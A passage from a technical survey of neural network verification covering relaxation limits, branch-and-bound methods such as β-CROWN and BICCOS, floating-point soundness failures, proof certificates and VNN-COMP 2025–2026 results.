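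Constraints that use several variables can express more. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation using all the inputs to the layer bounds y + ReLU(x − y) exactly on the unit square. The relaxation includes the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the sum is at most 1. Grouping unstable neurons, as kPoly does, would not help here because there is only one.

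However, Mao and colleagues also prove that even the smallest convex region around an entire layer is not enough for every network. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network can produce (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains all the possible values also contains that midpoint, where the output would be 0, even though the network's actual output is never below 1.

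If the property requires an output of at least 0.5, its largest true violation is −0.5, so the property holds. But the relaxation's upper bound on the violation is at least 0.5, so the verifier cannot decide whether the property holds. Constraints on later layers cannot remove the midpoint, because each one connects only neighbouring layers. Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as desired.

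Constraints that span several layers have the same problem if they always cover less than a fixed fraction of the network's depth. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting, between the two parts of the network, layers that leave values unchanged, until no constraint spans both parts. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh. A relaxation that covers the full depth can be exact, but then finding the region is as hard as the original problem. One example is the completely positive program, the NP-hard convex problem that doubly non-negative relaxations approximate.

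These theorems show that each relaxation fails on some networks, but not that it fails on a particular trained network. Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing the range that the verifier is meant to compute. They recommend that a complete verifier use convex relaxations to bound each case after splitting a query.

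## Splitting into cases until the answer is yes or no

When a relaxation leaves a property undecided, a verifier can divide the query into cases and bound each one separately. A case that fixes an unstable ReLU as on or off makes that neuron linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation and the bound usually gets tighter. Branch and bound repeats this step until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that the leading complete verifiers all work this way.

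### The search tree

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole query. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, set out the loop in four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on the violation.
2. If the bound is zero or less, the property holds throughout the case, so discard it.
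3. Otherwise, find the input at which the relaxed violation is largest and run the real network on it. If the output breaks the property, return no.
4. If it does not, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.

The verifier returns yes when the list is empty, and unknown if time runs out first.

In the small example, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. Splitting on z₁ creates two cases:

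- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. Only the second triangle remains, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The verifier discards this case.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, so y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This is still 3 at the input (1, 1).

The real network outputs 2 at (1, 1), so that input is not a counterexample. The relaxation gives a higher value because its triangle for the second neuron allows an output of 1 there, while the real neuron receives 0 and outputs 0. Splitting the open case on z₂ removes that triangle. If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, and if z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁, both of which are at most 2. The list is now empty, so the verifier returns yes after computing five bounds.

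A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 gives a left half with a bound of 4/3 and a right half with a bound of 8/3. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0 gives two quarters, each with a bound of exactly 2.5, so this tree also needs five bounds. Cutting at x₂ = 0 first would have given both halves a bound of 8/3 and required more cases. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. Li, Song and Li consider it intractable for images and split neurons instead.

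The cases are independent, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts of an input set simultaneously.

### Why the search ends

A ReLU network has a finite number of unstable neurons. Once a case fixes all of them, the network is linear on that case, and a linear program finds the true maximum. If the maximum is above zero, the input that attains it is a real counterexample; otherwise, the verifier can discard the case. In exact arithmetic, every branch of the tree therefore ends in a definite answer.

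In the worst case, the tree still grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so the method is practical only when most cases are resolved long before every neuron has a fixed state.

Not every kind of splitting makes a verifier complete. Fukuda and colleagues split on the difference between the values that one neuron receives when the network runs on two nearby inputs. If this difference is positive, the difference between the two ReLU outputs can still lie anywhere from zero up to that amount. Their verifier is incomplete because a relaxation remains after the split.

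If the search stops early, the largest bound over its current cases is still a valid bound on the whole query. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stopped their complete verifier early in this way. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, it proved 70.5% of images robust, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. The semidefinite method of Dathathri and colleagues proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

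### Pricing the splits

A split makes one neuron linear and excludes every input for which that neuron is in the other state. Linear programs can include this restriction as an extra inequality, but ordinary bound propagation leaves it out and maximises over the whole input set. This made no difference in the small example, because the largest value in each case happened to lie at an input that belonged to that case.

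Wang and colleagues introduced β-CROWN to account for the excluded inputs. In a case where z ≤ 0, the quantity −βz cannot be negative for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to the violation therefore keeps every upper bound valid within the case. Where z ≥ 0, the verifier adds +βz for the same reason. Let λ again be the coefficient of a neuron's output in the backward pass. The coefficient of the neuron's input becomes

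λ + β if the split fixes the neuron as on, and −β if it fixes it as off.

The rest of the pass stays the same, and β = 0 gives the ordinary CROWN bound.

To see the effect, suppose a backward pass has reached the input with the bound x₁ + 2x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Without that requirement, the maximum is 3, at (1, 1), which does not belong to the case. Pricing the split gives

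x₁ + 2x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂,

whose maximum over the square is |1 − β| + |2 − β|. This is 3 at β = 0, 2 at β = ½ and 1 at β = 1. The last value is exact, because the input (−1, 1) satisfies the requirement and attains it.

Gradient steps tune β together with the slopes α. As with α-CROWN, every step gives a valid bound, and the best values of α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the same intermediate bounds. Here, that program also includes the splits.

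The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose one split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and another requires x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds β(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = −β to the bound, so the bound falls without limit as β grows. The verifier can discard the case once the bound reaches zero. Wang and colleagues point out that CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so a search based on it needs a linear programming solver to be complete.

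β-CROWN was tested on 100 queries for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per query. The table gives average times and the share of queries that timed out.

| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 2,850 s; 68% | 2,417 s; 46% | 2,302 s; 40% |
| Splitting, with linear programs | 2,368 s; 36% | 2,871 s; 49% | 2,750 s; 39% |
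| Splitting, with α-CROWN | 695 s; 17% | 496 s; 9% | 106 s; 1% |
| Splitting, with β-CROWN | 226 s; 6% | 118 s; 3% | 6 s; 0% |

The second and last rows use the same rule for choosing neurons. On the base network, the search with linear programs worked through about 1,000 cases per query, and β-CROWN worked through about 510,000. β-CROWN processed over 5,000 times as many cases per second, partly because it ran on a GPU.

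### Choosing the neuron

BaBSR, the rule used in those two rows, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. The estimates need little computation but can be inaccurate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist splits, computes the actual bounds for both sides of each, and chooses the best. For β-CROWN on the base network, FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

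Davis and colleagues look further ahead. For the first few decisions, where a poor choice affects the whole tree, their method tries each candidate split, follows it with a second split and scores the results. In the verifier Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. If one side of a split fixes a neurons and the other fixes b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

This scoring favours balanced splits. Fixing five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while fixing nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8. An unbalanced split tends to leave one side almost as hard as the original case.

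A trial split can also produce facts that hold even if the verifier doesn't go on to make that split. If a neuron is always on in both halves, it is always on in the original case too. Davis and colleagues used this shortcut only in Marabou. In α,β-CROWN, tighter intermediate bounds can change the choice of lines and so loosen other bounds, which makes the shortcut unsafe.

The gains from looking two levels ahead depended on the verifier and the splitting rule it already used. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, queries that needed splitting ran 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the benchmark, and two more of them were solved. On one set of 235 queries, Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 instead of 30. The extra work helps mainly on hard queries. One hard query went from 538 seconds to 66, but an easy one went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

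Li, Song and Li use the failed proof to choose which neuron to split. The linear bound from the backward pass is largest at one corner of the input box. If the real network satisfies the property at that corner, their method measures how far each neuron's upper line lies above the real ReLU there and multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient.

A neuron with a wide interval can have a small gap. Suppose neuron A has an input between −2 and 18 and receives 8 at the chosen corner. Its ReLU output is 8 and its upper line is at 9, so the gap is 1. Neuron B has an input between −4 and 4 and receives 0. Its ReLU output is 0 and its upper line is at 2, so the gap is 2. If their coefficients are equal, the method splits B, even though A has the wider interval and the larger triangle. The method ignores gaps below the ReLU because the verifier can already reduce them by tuning α.

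On the deep CIFAR-10 network, this rule reduced the average number of cases from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8. On the wide network, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884 while the median fell from 5 to 4, which suggests that a few queries had very large trees. FSB had the smallest average tree on all three CIFAR-10 networks. On average, it was faster than the new rule on the base and wide networks but slower on the deep one.

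### Splitting curves and products

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces. Splitting a sine or sigmoid leaves curved pieces, but linear bounds can fit shorter pieces more tightly. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a framework that can split the input range of any supported operation at any point. For a product pq, it can split the range of p or q.

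The midpoint is often a poor place to split. Before verification, GenBaB tries different split points for each of many intervals and stores the one that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. During the search, it uses the split point stored for the nearest interval. Building the table took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model, and every query on that model can use the same table.

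GenBaB also needs a rule for choosing which neurons to split. BaBSR's estimate ignores part of the linear bound, and Shi and colleagues found that this makes it too inaccurate for many curved functions. Their rule reuses the linear bounds from the initial pass. These express each hidden value directly in terms of the input, so the rule can estimate the effect of a split without going back through all the earlier layers.

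One test of GenBaB used 100 CIFAR-10 queries for a network with sine activations, after removing queries that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could break. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 4. Splitting at midpoints with an adapted version of BaBSR proved 9. The new rule for choosing which neuron to split raised this to 56, and adding the stored split points raised it to 60, so the choice of neuron mattered much more than the choice of split point on this network.

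Another test used a network that plans the output of power plants. The properties included physical constraints with sines, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 queries. Of the other 22, the verifier proved 16 without splitting, 21 when it split only ReLUs with the new rule, and all 22 when it also split the other operations.

### Learning from closed cases

Ordinary branch and bound discards a proved case and keeps nothing from it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn these cases into extra constraints. Write s = 1 if a neuron is on and s = 0 if it is off. If the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on:

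s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

In the relaxation, each s can take any value from 0 to 1, so this inequality can tighten the bound before the verifier has split on either neuron. The BICCOS method passes the inequality to an extended version of GCP-CROWN, a bound propagation method that accepts cuts.

A cut taken straight from the tree usually has no effect on the rest of that tree. If the first split was on neuron 1, every case on the other side already has s₁ = 1, which satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones still prove the case. If "neuron 3 is off" is enough for a proof, the cut becomes s₃ = 1, which can help on both sides of the tree.

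BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different first splits before the main search, because a cut from one tree is valid in all the others. In the small example, the case z₁ ≤ 0 closes immediately, so any counterexample must have the first neuron on. A new tree that uses this fact needs only one split, on z₂, instead of two.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN on VNN-COMP queries about networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. BICCOS proved 125 of the 168 CIFAR-100 queries that an attack could not break, while β-CROWN proved 119. On TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, BICCOS proved 140 of 157 and β-CROWN proved 135. Cuts from a mixed-integer solver gave no improvement over β-CROWN (119 and 134 proved), because the solver does not scale to these networks.

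### Clipping the input set

Because there are so many cases, verifiers usually compute the intermediate bounds (those on hidden neurons) once, at the root of the tree, and then improve only the final bound. This leaves the intermediate bounds wider than each case requires. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, tightens them with linear inequalities that the search has already produced.

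One source of inequalities is the final bound itself, which may prove the property on part of the input set even when it fails on the whole. In the small example, the root bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≤ 2.5 already holds wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this smaller box, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper sides of the new triangles give

y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

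Clipping the box once therefore proves the property without any split.

Clip-and-Verify has two versions of this step. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box, as in the example, and recalculates the hidden limits from stored linear bounds. For one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while a new round of bound propagation took 10 seconds. Complete clipping applies the inequalities directly to each selected neuron, using one multiplier per inequality. It gives tighter limits but takes more computation. Both versions can also use inequalities from neuron splits.

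| Queries | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

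In the last row, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long, so fewer cases do not always mean a faster proof. On a much harder problem, the stability of a simulated quadrotor over a large range of states, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking about 29 hours.

Clipping also works alongside learned cuts. When Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran BICCOS on the CIFAR-100 queries, they proved 121 of them. Adding clipping raised that to 131.

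### Mixed-integer programs and clause learning

A mixed-integer program describes the same on-off choices in a single optimisation problem. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output a, it adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces a = 0, and setting s = 1 forces a = z. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. A general-purpose solver starts from that relaxation and runs its own branch and bound, adding cuts as it goes.

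Mixed-integer solvers have strong general techniques, but they don't use the network's layered structure to compute fast bounds on a GPU. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the mixed-integer solver timed out on 40% to 68% of queries. Such a solver can still be the better choice for small networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses one for them, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. On some small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues also spent 80% of the time limit on mixed-integer programs that tightened the intermediate bounds before splitting.

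NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses the search method of SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. It treats each neuron's state, on or off, as a true-or-false variable and uses bounds to detect combinations of states that cannot contain a counterexample. It then records a clause that rules out each such combination. For example, if no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both off, it records "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". If a later branch turns neuron 1 off, the clause forces neuron 3 on, so NeuralSAT doesn't have to split on neuron 3.

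This clause carries the same information as the BICCOS cut s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1. However, the clause has no effect until one of the two neurons is off, while the cut can tighten a numerical bound when both are still undecided.

### Attacks during the search

If a counterexample exists, an attack may find it in seconds, while branch and bound could close thousands of cases before reaching the one that contains it. In the setup that Davis and colleagues used, α,β-CROWN therefore starts with an attack. If the attack fails, α,β-CROWN tries to prove the whole query with bound propagation, and it splits the query into cases only if that proof fails.

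Many queries are settled without splitting. Across the six image benchmarks in the comparison, α,β-CROWN with FSB solved 617 queries. It needed branch and bound to prove 411 of them, and the attack or the initial bounds settled the other 206.

When a bound fails to prove the property, the verifier also runs the network on the input that the bound produced. If the output violates the property, the verifier can return "no" while many cases are still open.

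## Wrong verdicts: rounding errors, software bugs and proof checking

A sound algorithm can still give a false yes when a computer runs it, because soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic and a bug-free program. Real verifiers round their calculations and sometimes contain bugs, and the networks being checked also round their calculations.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for running networks, keeps 24 binary digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, 1 + M − M can come out as 0 or 1 in single precision when M = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The format cannot store M + 1, so the computer rounds it to M. Working from left to right therefore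 gives 0, while computing M − M first gives the correct answer, 1.

Rounding can make a verifier wrongly certify a network in two ways. The verifier's own rounding may push an upper bound below the true worst case. Or the verifier may correctly bound the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network computes something different because of rounding.

A verifier can prevent the first error by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down, so that its intervals always contain the exact result. This takes extra work, and not every tool does it. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when the verifier runs on a CPU.

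### Counterexamples to proved robustness

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found a systematic way to produce false "yes" verdicts. They trained robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer program. They then ran the same networks with five implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

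The implementations usually disagreed slightly as early as the first layer. Changing one pixel by up to a millionth also made the final scores jump irregularly. These jumps came from rounding, because no ReLU switched on or off during the changes, so the exact scores would have changed linearly.

Such small jumps can only change a label if the worst case is very close to the threshold. Jia and Rinard therefore constructed images for which it was:

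1. They darkened an image that MIPVerify had proved robust, stopping just before the proof would fail. The worst violation changes continuously with brightness, so some version of the image has a worst violation just below zero.
2. They made the property slightly stricter until MIPVerify returned a counterexample to it. This input satisfied the original property by a tiny margin.
3. They made random pixel changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, stayed inside the input set, and looked for changes that made the chosen implementation output a different label.

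This produced counterexamples to "proved" robustness for all five implementations. The images met the distance limit in double precision, the format Gurobi uses, so imprecise distance measurement did not cause the failures.

These images were deliberately extreme. On an ordinary query with a bound well below zero, errors of this size would not change the verdict. The attack matters when an adversary can choose the inputs. Jia and Rinard reject patches such as requiring a small safety margin, and a margin offers no protection if the adversary also chooses the weights.

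### Networks built to mislead a verifier

If someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, the supplier could design the network to exploit rounding. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver to craft networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks that made CROWN return wrong results, so bound propagation is vulnerable too if it ignores rounding.

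Even a verifier that bounds the exact network perfectly can miss a fault in the deployed one. Take the small example again, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and change the output to

y + 1 − s, where s = ReLU(1 + M − M).

Three neurons with constant outputs can supply the 1 and the two copies of M. In exact arithmetic s = 1, so the output is still y, which never exceeds 2. For the exact network, "yes" is therefore the right verdict on the property "output ≤ 2.5". But if the deployed network uses single precision and adds from left to right, s = 0 and the output at (1, 0) is 3.

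A verifier that uses double precision would miss the fault, because double precision can store M + 1. A verifier that uses single precision and rounds outwards would place M + 1 between M and M + 2, giving s a range of 0 to 2, and would correctly not certify the network. But if it computed M − M first, it would also miss the fault. The verifier has to allow for every order of operations that the deployed software might use. A network like this could pass every test on one machine and fail on another.

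Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network, either exactly or with safe limits on the error. Some methods already did this for networks that compute each weighted sum directly. In 2020 it was still unclear whether it would work well for faster convolution algorithms, which rearrange the arithmetic. As an alternative, they suggest quantised networks, which compute with integers and so avoid floating-point error.

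### Benchmarks with known answers

Ordinary benchmarks expose a false yes only if some tool finds a counterexample. One set of 200 queries in the 2026 competition concerned small image Transformers. Its designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. A verifier called ACT answered yes to all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all of ACT's answers counted as correct. The results do not show whether ACT's 77 additional answers were better proofs or undetected errors.

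Some benchmarks avoid this problem by building queries whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. One output reaches 1 if the input satisfies the formula, and the other is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists only if the formula is satisfiable. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 queries correctly. The judges marked as wrong 14 answers from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation.

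The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, which includes queries with counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient attacks. SuperSimple, which uses such an attack, found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the 60 queries, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the competition's main track.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, present VeriStress-GT, which generates queries that are robust by construction but hard to prove. For instance, some of its networks add

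ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c,

to the correct class's score. This difference is never negative, because ReLU never decreases. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately can lose that fact. If s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, interval arithmetic allows the difference to be as low as −0.5.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 of these robust queries. Marabou wrongly answered "no" on five, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the input set extended to 0.999 times the largest distance at which the network was robust.

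The property held in all 225 queries, so they could not reveal a verifier that wrongly answers yes. A separate test used input sets slightly too large for the property to hold, and one verifier still answered yes because of a bug in how it handled "or". A ten-class classifier violates the property if any of the nine wrong labels can win, but an optional preprocessing step kept only the result for the last label checked. The verifier therefore answered yes if an earlier label could win but the last could not. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

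Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For 31 of the 225 queries, the robust distance was computed by a mixed-integer solver, which is also subject to rounding error. For another 22, which use polynomial activations, the team searched from 50 starting points for a place where the label changes and treated a failed search as evidence of robustness, which it strongly supports but does not prove.

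### Error counts in the competitions

VNN-COMP publishes the number of incorrect results from each tool. In 2025, the organisers scored the results twice, once with an exact check of counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The table covers the main track in both years, and a dash means the tool did not take part.

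| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the results fit that explanation. On 1,080 queries about classifying sentences, Agate had 661 wrong answers, and the best tools found valid counterexamples to 662. Agate was probably finding real violations but recording them incorrectly.

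The same set of queries produced 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. Errors cluster like this when one defect affects many similar queries, so the totals are weak evidence of how often a tool would be wrong on a new problem.

SobolBox is a special case because it estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its yes answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Vibecheck had no incorrect results in 2026, although its team built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

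### When a counterexample counts

The 2025 results have two scorings because the organisers discovered that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. An input that broke the property on a team's machine might satisfy it on the organisers' machine. The tolerance was meant to allow for this, but it raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495. For every affected tool, the number of accepted yes answers fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose, so the extra errors were yes answers that the stricter check had accepted.

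A tolerance also changes the property being checked. If the property is y ≤ 2.5, an output of 2.4999995 satisfies it, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the same output counts as a violation. One tool could then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the altered one, and each result would be correct for the property that tool checked.

The 2026 rule keeps the original question. The input must lie in the input set exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the software on a CPU:

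- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and tools that answered yes lose points.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still earns full points, but tools that answered yes keep theirs.

For the property y ≤ 2.5 and a reference output of 2.49995, yes and no therefore both earn ten points.

The reference run rounds too, so it may put an output just above the threshold when the exact value lies just below it. The competition would then penalise a correct proof about the exact network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying which software to use makes the scoring reproducible, but that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

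### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make a yes as easy to check as a no by writing out a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. The verifiers covered here already compute most of what a certificate needs. As Troxell and colleagues describe, bound propagation produces a solution to a dual problem, and branch and bound produces a set of cases that cover the query, with a bound for each. Verifiers based on SAT solving produce a proof that no combination of neuron states allows a violation.

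For branch and bound, a complete certificate contains the tree of splits, the multipliers that prove each case, and further multipliers that justify the intermediate bounds. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input set and then checks the arithmetic in each case.

The small example shows what that arithmetic looks like. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = a₂. Suppose there were a violation, so that a₂ > 2.5. The certificate lists four inequalities that would have to hold together, with a multiplier for each:

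| Inequality | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ − x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1 | upper side of the triangle | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | input set | ½ |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | input set | ½ |
| −a₂ < −2.5 | assumed violation | 1 |

When the checker multiplies and adds, every variable on the left cancels and the right-hand side comes to −0.5. The resulting inequality, 0 < −0.5, is impossible, so this case contains no counterexample.

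The multipliers (1, ½, ½, 1) form a Farkas vector. Farkas's lemma guarantees that every set of linear inequalities with no solution has such a vector, so one exists for every case that a linear program can rule out. The multipliers are also a dual solution. The first three prove that a₂ is at most 2, which contradicts a₂ > 2.5.

Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound by weak duality, however the verifier found them. The verifier can therefore search for them in fast, imprecise arithmetic on a GPU, and the checker then evaluates the bound with exact fractions. In the earlier example with one multiplier, rounding μ from 0.5 to 0.4999 only raises the bound on y from 3 to 3.0002. Rounding the multipliers may make a proof fail in a close case, but it cannot make the checker accept a false property.

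A checker would also have caught the "or" bug, provided it read the property correctly. A valid certificate needs a proof for every wrong label, and the verifier had no proof for the label that could outscore the correct one.

Checking one case requires no search and takes roughly one pass through the network, but exact fractions can grow long and are poorly suited to computation on GPUs. The size of the certificate is another obstacle. β-CROWN's search can run to hundreds of thousands of cases, so a certificate could need on the order of 100,000 sets of multipliers. The intermediate bounds require up to two more sets for every hidden neuron, and any learned cuts need their own proofs.

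An exact proof protects against rounding and bugs in the verifier, but it applies only to the network as evaluated in exact arithmetic. The network with s = ReLU(1 + M − M) would still pass, because the property holds for it in exact arithmetic. To rule out the failure in deployment, a certificate would also have to cover the rounding in the deployed software.

By 2026, researchers were actively working on proof production. Ladner and colleagues cite work on it from 2022 onwards, including a method from NeuralSAT's developers for generating and checking proofs. But the competition still accepted a yes verdict without a certificate, and its organisers described mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, as they had the year before.

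## What verifiers can settle today

VNN-COMP is the broadest measure of what current verifiers can do, because its organisers run every tool themselves on a shared set of queries. In 2026, the best tool settled 94% of the main track's queries, meaning it gave a correct yes or no within the time limit. That figure depends heavily on the competition's networks and input sets, and on how the networks were trained.

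### The 2026 competition

The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. A benchmark enters this track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Ladner and colleagues ran the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chose its own machine, and the leading tools all used one with 32 virtual cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which averaged about 140 seconds per query and ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to about 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

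| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 1,725.5 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 1,000.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 665.3 |

The score gives every benchmark equal weight. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum is 2,400. Speed does not count as long as the tool finishes in time.

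SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting a query into cases. Its developer wanted to find out how much a non-expert could settle with modest computing power. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Still, a simple attack found most of the failures that any tool found, but most of the proofs needed more than a single round of bounding.

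Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck with Claude Code. It settled only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, whose core method dates from 2018. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and GPU-based branch and bound. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, also develops the verifier nnenum and helps organise the competition, so Vibecheck is not evidence of what a newcomer could build with Claude Code.

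One benchmark, on sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, accounts for nearly a third of the queries (1,080). α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, and more than half of the queries SuperSimple settled came from this benchmark. Of the remaining 2,293 queries, α,β-CROWN settled 91% and SuperSimple 32%.

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 queries, and 190 of them come from five image benchmarks: 77 on vision transformers, 40 on CIFAR-100 networks, 28 on small fully connected classifiers, 23 on TinyImageNet and 22 on networks from certified training. On most of the other benchmarks it settled everything. It also settled all 245 queries in the extended track, which holds the less popular benchmarks, although 154 of those answers were counterexamples.

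### Comparison with 2025

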